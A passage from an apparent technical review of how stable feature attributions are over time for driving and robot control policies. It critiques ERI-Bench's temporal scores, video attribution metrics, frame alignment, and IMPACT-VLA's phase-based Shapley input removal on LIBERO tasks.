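ERI-Bench, the accompanying benchmark, uses four datasets: brain-wave recordings (EEG), smartphone sensor readings labelled by activity, hourly electricity demand in five Norwegian zones, and small photographs from CIFAR-10. The demand forecaster is an LSTM, while the networks for brain waves and activity have no memory. Sengupta and colleagues left the photographs out of the main comparison because drift in high-dimensional images is not directly comparable with drift in sensor data.

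Three of the explainers, DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, compare the input with a reference input. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values, Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input, and DeepLIFT traces the difference in output back through the network. Permutation importance shuffles one feature at a time and measures the effect. Mutual information and HSIC measure statistical dependence between a feature and the output, and MCIR, from the team's earlier work, adjusts for features that carry the same information. The table gives the temporal drift as published.

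| Explainer | Brain waves | Activity | Electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0236 | 0.0034 | 0.9486 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.0121 | 0.0114 | 0.8752 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0263 | 0.0140 | 0.9481 |
| Permutation importance | 0.4746 | 0.4183 | 0.9369 |
| Random numbers | 0.0042 | 0.0021 | 0.0061 |
| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HSIC | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Taken at face value, the scores make attributions for electricity demand the least smooth, with ERI-T between 0.51 and 0.53 for the first four explainers. But they also rank random numbers as smoother than every explainer except MCIR. Random numbers drawn afresh at each step should be among the least smooth attributions possible, and the paper describes the random baseline as extremely unstable. The column for retraining, not reproduced here, contains a drift of −0.2885, but drift is an average distance and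 cannot be negative.

Both oddities would disappear if these columns contained scores under the older formula instead of drifts. Random numbers would then score close to 0, while mutual information and HSIC would score a perfect 1, consistent with the paper's statement that their scores are near-maximal. Integrated Gradients would score 0.95 on electricity demand, as in the paper's worked example for load forecasting.

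However, other evidence suggests that some of the table's values are drifts. The text reports an ERI-T of 0.9769 for Integrated Gradients on brain waves, which the newer formula gives for a drift of 0.0236. MCIR's zeros also make sense only as drifts. The table may therefore mix drifts and ERI-T scores. How the values are read determines whether attributions for electricity demand were the smoothest or the least smooth. Until someone checks the code, the temporal results cannot support a ranking of explainers.

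Even a corrected table would not show how attributions behave in closed-loop control. The benchmark's input sequences are fixed in advance, so a model's output, such as a demand forecast or an activity label, does not affect its later inputs. In a car, a policy that steers smoothly receives camera images that change more smoothly, which tends to raise ERI-T even if its attributions respond to images in exactly the same way as another policy's. Comparing two policies by ERI-T therefore partly compares how they drive.

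The paper's guidance on sample size does not apply to a drive either, because it assumes independent samples and neighbouring frames are not independent. The paper suggests that about 600 samples are enough to estimate a score to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, although its formula gives 738.

### Sampling rate and units

If an attribution drifts steadily by 0.2 between frames, ERI-T is 1/1.2, or 0.83. If the camera records the same drive at twice the frame rate, drift between frames halves to 0.1 and ERI-T rises to 0.91, even though the policy and explainer are unchanged. Dividing drift by the time between frames would remove this effect for steady motion, but not for random noise in the explainer, which may be just as large between closer frames.

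Noh and Chan (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, studied networks that outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound video. For one of them, a U-Net that processes each frame separately, the average correlation between attribution maps was 0.991 for neighbouring frames, 0.950 for frames four apart and 0.890 for frames ten apart. A reader who didn't know the frame spacing might mistake the difference between 0.991 and 0.890 for a difference in network quality.

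The score also depends on the units and the distance measure. In the linear compressor controller of the previous section, the SHAP value for demand fell from 0.8 to −0.8 in four equal steps. With Euclidean distance, drift is 0.4 per step and ERI-T is 0.71. Expressing the compressor setting in per cent instead of as a fraction raises drift to 40 and lowers ERI-T to 0.02. The controller's gradient scores 1 in either unit because it never changes.

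The paper's appendix lists cosine distance for ERI-T, with values limited to a fixed range. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two attribution vectors. It ignores the vectors' overall size, which solves the problem of units. But this also means it gives zero drift when every attribution halves or doubles at once, and an engineer might well want to know about a sudden rise in a policy's sensitivity. It is undefined when either vector is all zeros, as the SHAP values are in the middle of that example.

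Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so the published drift of 3.8741 must have come from a different distance or a different scaling. Sengupta and colleagues recomputed scores with three distances and found that the rankings of explainers stayed similar, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. This supports comparing explainers within one experiment, but not using an absolute threshold such as 0.9, which means little without knowing the distance, the normalisation and the frame rate.

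### Constant explanations

An explainer that returns the same attribution at every step has zero drift and an ERI-T of 1. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and include such an explainer in a synthetic test. They also measure usefulness by how well a simple model can predict the target from the features each explainer ranks highest.

| Explanation | ERI-T | Usefulness (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |
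| Average attribution | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Based on the label only | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.87 |

Of the four explanations tested on the synthetic task, the most useful was the least smooth. That is too little evidence to establish a general trade-off between smoothness and usefulness, and the paper reports that in a separate test on Norwegian electricity data, explainers with high overall ERI scores were more useful. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that an explanation must be reliable to be useful, at least if reliability includes ERI-T.

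The paper addresses this by combining the index with a minimum requirement for usefulness. It also argues that ERI does not measure smoothness, because ERI concerns realistic changes and not just tiny ones. This distinction makes no difference for ERI-T, because its formula depends only on the average change between successive attributions.

### Global measures with no local explanation

Mutual information and HSIC describe a whole dataset. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and HSIC detects dependence, including nonlinear dependence, by comparing similarities between data points. Computed over an hour of driving, either measure might show that the position of the lane markings is strongly related to steering. Because that score contains no information about individual frames, its drift between frames 900 and 901 would be zero even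 if the policy switched from relying on the lane markings to relying on the kerb.

The paper gives two accounts of how the benchmark used these measures. According to a footnote, their attributions are constant by definition, which explains the high scores. According to the description of the experiments, the team estimated dependence separately around each input, using small random changes. Those estimates would vary between inputs and would be unlikely to give exactly the same figure on three datasets. According to another footnote, the published values for the two measures are dependence scores used for reference, not measurements of drift.

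The MCIR paper describes its explanations as dependent on the input, but the published formula contains only quantities averaged over the data, such as the information a feature adds beyond its correlated neighbours. Its drift is therefore always exactly zero. Such scores can help decide which sensors matter overall, but their smoothness is not evidence that explanations of individual control actions are stable.

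### Overlap, persistence and centre of mass

Researchers who explain video models usually compare attribution maps using methods that account for where the highlights are. In *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025) used three scores for two networks that detect deepfakes. One network, Xception, uses single frames, and the other, based on VGG11, uses the motion between frames. Their explainer adds noise to a network's internal features to find the least information that preserves its prediction.

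The first score is the overlap between the highlighted regions Mₜ and Mₜ₊₁ of successive frames, known as intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_t=\frac{|M_t\cap M_{t+1}|}{|M_t\cup M_{t+1}|}$$

The second is meant to capture how persistently a region stays highlighted. For N frames of width W and height H, where M is 1 at highlighted pixels and 0 elsewhere, it is

$$\mathrm{TCS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{x,y}M_i(x,y)}{WH}$$

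As printed, this score is only the average share of the image that is highlighted, so shuffling the frames would not change it. A highlight that alternates between the left and right halves of the image scores 0.5, and so does one that stays on the left half, even though the overlap between consecutive frames is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

On fake videos, the motion network had a persistence score of 0.86 and the single-frame network 0.43. Solopova and colleagues concluded that the motion network's maps were more consistent over the whole video. But if they used the printed formula, the higher score means that those maps highlighted twice as much of the image. Larger regions also overlap more by chance. If two regions each cover a fraction a of the image and are placed independently, their expected overlap is roughly a/(2 − a), which is 0.76 for the motion network and 0.27 for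 the single-frame network. The measured overlaps were 0.76 for the motion network and 0.82 for the single-frame network. The motion network's maps therefore overlapped about as much as expected by chance, while the single-frame network's overlapped far more.

The third score follows the centroid of the highlighted region, cᵢ, and divides its average movement by the image diagonal:

$$\mathrm{RPI}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{W^2+H^2}}\cdot\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\lVert c_i-c_{i-1}\rVert$$

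Lower values mean less movement. The scores of 0.026 and 0.034 on fake videos correspond to about 33 and 45 pixels in images 924 pixels wide. A centroid can stay still even when the highlights change completely, for example if a map highlights both edges of the road in one frame and the middle of the lane in the next.

The way the team prepared the videos also affected these results. They cropped each frame to the face, which removed much of the movement that would have lowered the overlap. They also kept only selected keyframes, so the time between two compared maps could vary.

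### Correlation between maps

Noh and Chan measured overlap and centroid movement too, but their main score is the average Pearson correlation, ρ, between successive maps:

$$\bar\rho=\frac{\rho_2+\rho_3+\dots+\rho_T}{T-1},\qquad \rho_t=\rho\bigl(E(x_{t-1}),\,E(x_t)\bigr)$$

A plain correlation is unaffected by changes in a map's overall brightness and contrast, unlike the SSIM used in the noise tests on lane-keeping networks. It still changes when the highlighted regions move.

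Besides the U-Net, they tested networks with memory that combine five frames. For each network, they computed Grad-CAM maps from three layers: one before the frames are combined, one just after, and one near the output. With neighbouring frames, the average correlations for one network were 0.179, 0.309 and 0.997, all on the same 2,552 test samples. A researcher could therefore call that network's explanations highly unstable or almost perfectly stable, depending on the layer.

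Noh and Chan conclude that their scores cannot distinguish real changes in the network's internal features from instability in the explanation. Accuracy cannot distinguish them either, because the networks outlined the ventricle about equally well. Noh and Chan suggest comparing the maps with an independent measurement of the heart's motion.

### Aligning the frames

All of these scores penalize a map that correctly follows a moving object. Suppose a policy responds to a car that is 40 pixels wide and moves 10 pixels to the right between frames. A map that follows the car has an overlap of 30/50, or 0.6, and a centroid movement of 10 pixels. A faulty map that stays on the patch of road where the car used to be scores better, with an overlap of 1 and no movement.

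The solution is to move the first map in the same way as the scene before comparing it with the second. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, did this for still photographs. They cropped and enlarged part of an image M with a known transformation t, then compared two maps:

$$\text{stability}=\operatorname{corr}\bigl(t(E(M)),\,E(t(M))\bigr)$$

Spearman correlation measures how closely two attribution maps agree on the ranking of pixels by importance, ignoring the scores themselves. The first map is computed from the original image, then cropped and enlarged in the same way as the image. The second is computed from the cropped image. If the highlights stay on the same objects, the two maps should match.

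They also compared successive frames without aligning them, using videos made from photographs by simulating a camera that zooms in by a factor of 1.5 over 75 frames and then back out. The zoom changes by about half a per cent per frame, so objects barely move between neighbouring frames.

The two tests can rank models differently. Grad-CAM's maps were slightly more stable between successive frames on the vision transformer ViT-B/32 than on ResNet50, a convolutional network (correlations of 0.966 and 0.961), but much less stable after cropping (0.669 and 0.878). Cropping changes the image more than advancing one video frame does, so some of the drop in correlation may come from the size of the change.

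Highly stable maps did not always highlight the right object. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM++ was more stable between frames than Grad-CAM (0.987 against 0.961), but only 20.4 per cent of its highlighting fell on objects of the correct class, compared with 30.5 per cent for Grad-CAM. However, Raatikainen and Rahtu found that methods with clearly poor stability also tended to be inaccurate, and they regard sufficient stability as a precondition for a good map.

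In a rollout, nobody knows the transformation in advance. Software has to estimate how each part of the scene moved, for example from optical flow, which tracks small patches between frames. If Wₜ is the estimated movement, aligned drift is

$$d\bigl(W_t(E(x_{t-1})),\,E(x_t)\bigr)$$

For the car above, this gives the tracking map an overlap of 1 and the stationary map 0.6, which reverses the ranking. A simulator could supply the exact movement, but a real camera cannot. Optical flow errors are common at object edges, where attribution maps are often bright, and these errors would show up as false drift. Newly visible areas have no earlier position, so the comparison must leave them out.

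Alignment also assumes that importance should move with objects, which is not always right for a controller. A lane-keeping network might rely on whatever marking lies 20 metres ahead. As the car advances, each painted dash moves down the image, but a faithful map stays at the same height and highlights the next dash. This map would have high aligned drift and low ordinary drift. Reporting both would show whether the highlights move with objects or stay at fixed positions in the image.

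### Methods that build in smoothness

IncX, a method for explaining object detectors on video, transforms the attribution map from one frame to produce the map for the next, which avoids computing a full explanation for every frame. Aligned drift is therefore close to zero by design, since the second map is a transformed copy of the first. If the detector stops relying on a cyclist's wheels and starts relying on the helmet, the transformed map may still highlight the wheels.

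BADAS-2.0, which predicts collisions from dashcam video, weights attention over time. Temporal weighting can substantially improve a smoothness score even when the model is as changeable as before. For example, if a raw attribution alternates between 0 and 1 at every frame, drift is 1 and ERI-T is 0.5. If the display shows the average of each new value and the previously displayed one, it settles into alternating between 1/3 and 2/3, so drift falls to 1/3 and ERI-T rises to 0.75.

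A high smoothness score for either system therefore results mostly from its design and is weak evidence about the model. For a temporally weighted map, a researcher can compute the score before applying the weighting. A carried map has no earlier version to score, so the researcher would have to compute fresh attributions for a sample of frames and measure how much the carried maps differ from them.

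## Robot policies re-run with inputs removed

Smoothness scores compare the explanations of successive actions, but an operator usually wants to know which inputs a robot needs to finish its task. Li and colleagues came close to testing this when they switched off a driving network's inputs one at a time, each for a whole drive. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) removed an input for only part of a run, let the robot continue, and recorded whether it succeeded.

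The experiments used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy, on 30 simulated tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot arms that handle everyday objects. A vision-language-action policy is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA-OFT's four inputs are an image of the whole scene, an image from a camera on the robot's wrist, the instruction, and proprioception, which is the robot's reading of its own arm and gripper.

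### Dividing a run into blocks

For each task, Kim and Park began with one run in which the robot succeeded with all its inputs intact. They divided this reference run into phases at the points where the robot's actions changed. For each action channel, such as the gripper command, they scored every possible dividing step c:

$$C(c)=\sqrt{\frac{n_L\,n_R}{n_L+n_R}}\;\bigl|\bar a_{\text{before}}-\bar a_{\text{after}}\bigr|$$

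Here n_L and n_R are the numbers of steps before and after c, and the two averages are in units of the channel's standard deviation over the run. A channel's strongest change counts if it scores above 5. In a 100-step run, a gripper that closes once and stays closed scores 10.

OpenVLA-OFT produces actions in chunks of eight and takes in no new input until it has executed all eight. An experimenter therefore can't remove an input partway through a chunk, so Kim and Park moved each phase boundary to the nearest multiple of eight. For example, a boundary at step 43 moves to step 40. The tasks had three to six phases, and half had five.

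A block is one input during one phase, such as the wrist camera during phase 2. Five phases and four inputs make 20 blocks. Kim and Park removed a block by replacing its input with something uninformative throughout the phase. In the main experiments, they replaced a camera image with the average of many frames from the same group of tasks, a proprioceptive reading with the average reading, and the instruction with empty text.

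The policy then ran again from the same starting state. At every query, it received current observations, except for the replaced inputs. If the gripper missed a bowl because the wrist camera was uninformative, later images showed the bowl still on the table, and the policy could try again.

The phase boundaries stayed at the times set by the reference run, so the blocks match stages of the task only while the new run keeps pace with the reference. If the reference robot grasps an object between steps 64 and 96, and an earlier replacement makes the new run 40 steps late, removing the wrist camera between those steps affects the approach to the object, not the grasp.

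### The number of runs

Kim and Park used Shapley values to divide the credit for success among the blocks. They started with every block removed, restored the blocks one at a time in random order, and ran the whole task after each restoration. If the robot went from failure to success when they restored the wrist camera in phase 2, that block got a credit of 1 for that order. A block whose restoration turned success into failure got −1. A block's score is its average credit over 128 random orders.

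With 20 blocks, each order takes 21 runs, including the one with everything removed, so 128 orders take 2,688 runs for each type of replacement. Computing the Shapley values exactly would require the success rate for all 1,048,576 subsets of the blocks. A task with six phases has 24 blocks, so sampling takes 3,200 runs, while the exact computation would require success rates for 16,777,216 subsets. Over all 30 tasks, sampling takes 77,568 runs per replacement type, and Kim and Park used four types.

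Re-running a policy with inputs removed is feasible in a simulator but would be difficult on a real robot. If a run takes 15 seconds and resetting the objects takes another 30, testing one type of replacement for the removed inputs would take about 34 hours for a single five-phase task.

Sampling also leaves some error. With 128 orders, a block that gets a credit of 1 in a tenth of them and 0 in the rest has a score of 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.027. The scores of all the blocks add up to at most 1, so 20 blocks can't average more than 0.05, and many neighbours in the ranking must be too close to separate. When Kim and Park tested the method with 128 orders on small artificial games with known Shapley values, the mean error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the true scores was above 0.89. This is accurate enough to find the few most important blocks, but not to rank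 the minor ones.

### Importance that changes during a run

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between adjacent phases. The pattern varied by task group. In LIBERO-Spatial, the wrist camera mattered most early on, and proprioception became more important later. In LIBERO-Object, the wrist camera was also important early, and the scene camera became more important towards the end. In LIBERO-Goal, the instruction mattered most at the start, followed by the wrist camera and proprioception.

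The count of 25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because sampling error alone could produce many of these changes. If the top input in each phase were picked at random from the four, it would change at least once in nearly all 30 tasks. Ties also complicate the count, because Kim and Park treated inputs with equal scores as jointly dominant. Only 37 of the 92 changes in the dominant set replaced the whole set.

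*Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), a study of camera faults, provides better evidence for real shifts. Suh, Han and colleagues tested two other vision-language-action policies, π0.5 and GR00T, on the same three groups of LIBERO tasks. They either blacked out one camera's image or froze it on the last frame before the fault. The fault began either at the start of the run or after the gripper had closed. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, with a frozen camera.

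| Policy | Frozen camera | From the start | After the gripper closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Scene | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| π0.5 | Wrist | 0.0 | 69.3 |
| GR00T | Scene | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| GR00T | Wrist | 0.0 | 26.0 |

A later fault affects less of the run, so some improvement is expected with either camera. But starting the fault later helped far more with the wrist camera than with the scene camera, especially for π0.5. Once the robot is holding the object, it apparently needs the wrist camera less but still has to see where to put the object down. An attribution that shifted from the wrist camera to the scene camera at that point would be correct, but a score such as ERI-T would penalize the shift.

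Steady reliance on one input can be a fault in the policy. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared a policy that used only cameras with one that also used proprioception. While the camera-only policy performed an assembly task, they let the policy with proprioception choose the actions for ten steps at a time. This did little harm while the arm was moving steadily, but clearly reduced success when the motion changed, for example when the robot had to locate the base for assembly.

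Lu and colleagues argue that proprioception makes the next action easy to predict during most of training, so the policy learns too little from the images and lacks the visual skill it needs when the arm must find a new target. They did not compute attributions over a run, but their account suggests that the worse policy would have had steadier attributions, because it kept relying on proprioception when it should have used the images.

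### Deletion and insertion tests

A ranking of blocks is useful only if the top blocks are the ones the robot needs. Kim and Park tested this in closed loop. In the deletion test, they removed the top one to five blocks in a ranking, ran the task again and measured how much the success rate fell. In the insertion test, they removed everything except the top one to five blocks and measured how much the success rate recovered. They summarised each test as an area under the curve, where higher is better. The table gives the results with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

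| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-VLA | 0.810 (0.746–0.861) | 0.104 (0.050–0.163) |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 (0.743–0.846) | 0.082 (0.035–0.144) |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 (0.697–0.851) | 0.017 (0.002–0.035) |
| Immediate change in action | 0.670 (0.548–0.777) | 0.030 (0.002–0.062) |
| Random order | 0.278 (0.228–0.325) | 0.005 (0.001–0.009) |

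The fourth method ranks blocks by how much the policy's next action changes when an input changes, which resembles the gradients in the driving studies. The method's deletion interval overlaps slightly with IMPACT-VLA's, but both methods ranked the blocks of the same 30 tasks, and a task-by-task comparison showed a clear difference in both tests.

The immediate change in a policy's actions can be misleading, as in Suh and colleagues' tests with a frozen wrist camera. During the first 20 steps after the camera froze, the policies' movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as with a working camera, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Between steps 50 and 79, the similarity was close to zero, and very few of these runs succeeded. Testing only the next action would have suggested that freezing the camera hardly mattered. Such a test can also overstate an input's importance,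 because a large change in one action may do no harm if the robot corrects it at the next query.

The deletion test somewhat favours IMPACT-VLA because the method's scores come from success rates under average-image replacement, and the test measures success rates under the same replacement from the same starting state. A fairer test would use a different replacement or starting state.

The parts of the method that require more runs made little difference to the ranking. Kim and Park also computed Shapley values separately within each phase, leaving the inputs in all other phases intact, and found no clear difference from the full method. With four inputs, each phase has 16 subsets, so five phases require 76 distinct conditions, because all five share the condition with nothing removed. Even with 16 runs per condition, that is 1,216 runs, less than half the number for the full method. Removing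 one block at a time takes fewer still, and its deletion score was also not clearly lower. It did worse on insertion, probably because it gives little credit to an input when another can substitute for it.

All the insertion scores are low because a robot that can see for only one or two phases of a task rarely finishes it. This leaves little room to distinguish good rankings from poor ones.

Another comparison tested whether dividing the run into phases by changes in action was worthwhile. Kim and Park added up each input's scores over the run, replaced the input with the highest total and measured the fall in success. The fall was 0.948 with their phases, 0.931 with phases of equal length and 0.915 with no phases. The differences were statistically clear but small. Because the scores were totals for the run, the comparison shows that phases help to pick the most important input overall,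 but it doesn't test whether the method identifies when each input matters.

### Inputs that make up for one another

Some inputs matter only when others are missing. Let i be an earlier block, j a later one, and V(S) the success rate when only the blocks in S are intact. Kim and Park measured the interaction between i and j as

$$I_{ij}=\bigl[V(S\cup\{i,j\})-V(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]-\bigl[V(S\cup\{j\})-V(S)\bigr]$$

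averaged over different sets S of other intact blocks. The first bracket is what the later block adds when the earlier one is present, and the second is what it adds when the earlier one is missing. Suppose the success rate is 90 per cent with both blocks, 85 per cent with only the earlier one, 80 per cent with only the later one and 30 per cent with neither. The later block then adds 5 points if the earlier block is present and 50 points if it is missing, so the interaction is −0.45. A negative value suggests that one block can partly replace the other, and a positive value suggests that they work best together.

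Kim and Park found 1,046 pairs of blocks with a negative interaction, meaning that the later block adds more to the success rate when the earlier one is missing. In these pairs, the later block added 0.025 on average when the earlier block was present and 0.082 when it was missing, about 3.3 times as much. Some increase was certain because the pairs were selected for it. This selection also favours pairs that looked negative by chance, so 3.3 is probably an overestimate.

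The effect was weaker but still present when Kim and Park repeated the measurement with new sets of intact blocks. The average interaction was −0.066 (interval −0.106 to −0.029) for 38 of the strongest negative pairs, and 0.006 for pairs chosen for having almost no interaction. The positive interactions were larger and more consistent, averaging 0.182 over 52 pairs.

Attributions can change during a run because how much a policy relies on an input can depend on what the policy received much earlier. If the scene camera fails early on, the wrist camera may become more important later, even though the wrist camera, the instruction and the policy haven't changed. Finding such dependencies takes many runs. A five-phase task has 160 pairs of blocks from different phases, and measuring each pair with 32 sets of other blocks would take 20,480 runs if the researchers reused none of them.

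### Recovering the path and recovering the task

After temporarily losing an input, a robot may return to the path it took in the reference run, or it may complete the task by a different path. Kim and Park measured these two kinds of recovery separately. In behavioural recovery, the later input brings the gripper back towards its reference path after the earlier loss has pushed it away. In functional recovery, the later input raises the chance of success after the loss by more than it does in an undisturbed run. The table gives the percentage of block pairs in which each kind occurred, averaged over tasks.

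| Recovery | Positive interaction | Negative interaction | Almost no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 20.0 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| Functional | 6.0 | 81.3 | 18.8 |
| Both | 2.0 | 18.8 | 6.3 |

The gripper returned towards its path most often in the pairs with almost no interaction between the earlier loss and the later input, so returning to the path is poor evidence that one input has made up for another. Of the pairs with negative interactions, 62.5 per cent showed functional recovery without behavioural recovery. The average distance from the reference path in this group grew from 2.4 cm to 10.5 cm over the run.

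The 81.3 per cent figure partly reflects how the pairs were chosen, because functional recovery is itself a negative interaction, measured with all the other blocks intact. Kim and Park acknowledge this overlap. Their path measurement also compares positions at the same time step, so a delay counts as a departure from the path. A gripper that followed the right path at 20 cm per second, but half a second late, would appear to be 10 cm away from it.

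The distinction between following the same path and completing the task matters whenever explanations are judged by whether the robot behaves as before. Two runs may both succeed but follow different paths, and therefore have different images and attributions.

### Shapley values for long-term reward

Before IMPACT-VLA, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced SVERL, which divides an agent's expected total reward among the features it observes. The paper illustrates the difference between explaining an action and explaining its result with an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right if it doesn't. Because both routes are equally short, the sign fully explains the turn but contributes nothing to the agent's performance.

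The local version of SVERL hides a feature only when the agent is in the state being examined, and the global version hides it throughout. Each block in IMPACT-VLA hides an input for one phase, so it falls between the two.

In one of Beechey and colleagues' examples, a taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Before the pick-up, knowing the passenger's location contributed a great deal to the expected reward, while knowing the destination reduced it, because an agent that knew only the destination was more likely to drive there with an empty taxi. Once the passenger was on board, knowing the destination helped. Beechey and colleagues calculated these values exactly for a fixed policy, so the destination's attribution changed sign because the taxi had picked up the passenger, not because of random sampling or retraining.

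SVERL also treats missing information differently. Kim and Park feed the policy an average image, whereas SVERL averages the policy's behaviour over the states it visits that match the features still visible. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* argues that we can't interpret a policy's response to a combination of values that no real state could have. An average of many camera frames is such an input. However, SVERL can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores if that feature is correlated with one the policy uses. For instance, if a robot relied only on its wrist camera, its proprioceptive reading might get some of the credit because it helps predict what the camera saw.

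The calculations are feasible for small problems such as the taxi, but explaining performance exactly requires estimating the expected reward for every combination of state and visible features. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate these quantities for many states at once. This avoids separate calculations but adds the networks' own errors. Beechey and colleagues had suggested grouping features to reduce the computation, and IMPACT-VLA in effect does this by treating a whole camera image as one input.

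### Phases based on the robot's state

*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, a March 2026 study of HalfCheetah, identified ten phases from the robot's state rather than from elapsed time. It grouped similar states from a sample of 5,000, collected over five runs, and chose the number of groups that made the next phase easiest to predict from the current one. A landing therefore belongs to the same phase whether it comes early or late in the run. If IMPACT-VLA also assigned phases by the robot's state, a delayed robot would still lose its wrist camera during the grasp, as intended. However, unfamiliar states after a failed grasp might not fit any phase.

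The study also shows that an average over a whole run can hide differences within a single phase. After phase 5, when the robot is in the air, it moved to phase 0 or phase 6 about equally often. The researchers fitted a separate simple model to each case and found that the body's tilting speed contributed more to the joint torques when phase 6 followed. Phase 5 accounts for only 546 of the 5,000 states, or 11 per cent.

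The study did not remove any inputs or repeat any runs, and its simple models account for only 61 to 90 per cent of the variation in the policy's actions, depending on the phase. The link between tilting speed and phase 6 is therefore a correlation. To test whether the link is causal, someone could replace the tilting-speed reading during phase 5 and count how often phase 6 still followed.

### Other policies and other replacements

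Kim and Park tested one policy in one simulator, and other policies rely on their inputs differently. *DeRail* (2026) compares five policies that succeed in 94.2 to 98.5 per cent of LIBERO runs with normal inputs. All five depended heavily on vision, and several still completed many tasks without the original instruction. Their reliance on proprioception varied much more. The late importance of proprioception in OpenVLA-OFT may therefore be specific to that policy.

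Each task also had only one reference run, with one starting state. A different successful run could have different phase boundaries, and Kim and Park leave it to future work to study how this would affect the attributions.

To see whether the choice of replacement mattered, they repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images. The rank correlations between the scores ranged from 0.734 to 0.816, and the three most important blocks were mostly the same. But the paper lists only one replacement each for proprioception and the instruction. If those stayed the same, half the blocks had the same replacement in every version, which would tend to raise the agreement.

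Replacing proprioception with its average reading is a particular problem for comparisons between phases, because the error grows as the arm moves away from its average position. Proprioception could seem more important late in a task simply because the arm is further from that position.

Suh and colleagues found that the ranking of two cameras can reverse depending on what replaces the camera image. When one of GR00T's cameras went black after the gripper had closed, the success rate was 72.7 per cent without the scene camera and 58.0 per cent without the wrist camera, so the wrist camera was more important. When the image froze instead, the success rate was 9.3 per cent with the scene camera frozen and 26.0 per cent with the wrist camera frozen, so the scene camera was more important. Unlike a black image, a frozen one is a real view of the scene, but it becomes more misleading as the robot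 moves. The ranking can therefore depend on the replacement even when the replacement is realistic.

Success is also a coarse measure of a run. On a real robot with its scene camera blacked out, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in nine of ten trials, but in two of those nine the robot touched something other than the block. If success is the value, those two runs count as perfect, and an input that only prevented such contact would get no credit. The same calculation could use unwanted contact or excessive force as the value, and could then rank the inputs quite differently.

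## Should consistent inputs yield consistent explanations?

A robot that has just picked up a bowl may need different cameras than it did a moment earlier, so its explanations should change. The demand for consistency applies when the input stays the same. For a policy that runs for thousands of steps, "the same input" can mean several things, and whether the demand is reasonable depends on which meaning is used.

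### What has to match

Consider a lane-keeping policy with memory. In each frame, it estimates one steering angle from the lane marking, m, and another from the kerb, k. Its internal state h, a number between 0 and 1, records how clearly the marking showed in earlier frames and sets how much weight the marking gets:

$$\text{action}=h\,m+(1-h)\,k$$

Suppose m and k are both 2° in some frame, and h is 0.9 if the frame follows a stretch of fresh paint and 0.1 if it follows worn paint. The policy commands 2° either way, but the gradient with respect to m and k is (0.9, 0.1) after fresh paint and (0.1, 0.9) after worn paint. Both explanations are correct. An explainer that had only the frame and the command would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

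Action chunking can also give identical frames different correct explanations. A frame that arrives during the fourth action of an OpenVLA-OFT chunk has no influence on the fifth, so its correct attribution for that action is zero. An identical frame that arrives at the next query may determine the whole next chunk.

If the frame and the internal state both match, the network computes the same function of the frame, so a faithful attribution for that frame must be the same. The random seed must also match if the policy samples its actions, unless the explainer works on the average action. The history must match too if the explanation credits earlier frames. For example, if a policy's state is the sum of its last two readings, the histories (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same state and action, but the credit belongs to different frames.

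With all of this fixed, only random sampling in the explainer can make two explanations differ. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) measures consistency as the expected similarity between two independent explanations of the same input, which is negative if they contradict each other. Nothing in the policy could justify such a contradiction, so explanations should always be consistent in this case.

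Inputs rarely repeat exactly on a road, however, and most of the disagreement is about inputs that are only similar. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes two definitions of stability. One requires similar explanations for similar instances, and the other, which is narrower, requires minimal change in the explanation when unimportant features vary slightly. The narrower definition allows an explanation to change when something important does, but to apply it, a tester must already know which features are unimportant, which is what the explanation was supposed to show.

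### The case for consistency

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons for requiring explanations to be robust. First, an explanation meant to be valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point, whatever form it takes. Second, people may want to use an explanation to predict what the model will do on nearby inputs, which works only if the simplified account can stand in for the model there. They require robustness only within small neighbourhoods, because they see no reason to expect uniform explanations for very distant inputs.

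Both reasons also apply to control. By the time an operator has read the map for frame 900, the car is ten or more frames past it. If the map is valid only at frame 900, the operator can't use it to understand what the policy is doing now.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) call an interpretation fragile if someone can make an indistinguishable image that gets the same label but a substantially different interpretation. They were concerned with people who act on explanations. For example, a clinician might use the highlighted part of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. If a visually identical image had a different part highlighted, the clinician would have reason to worry even if both diagnoses were correct.

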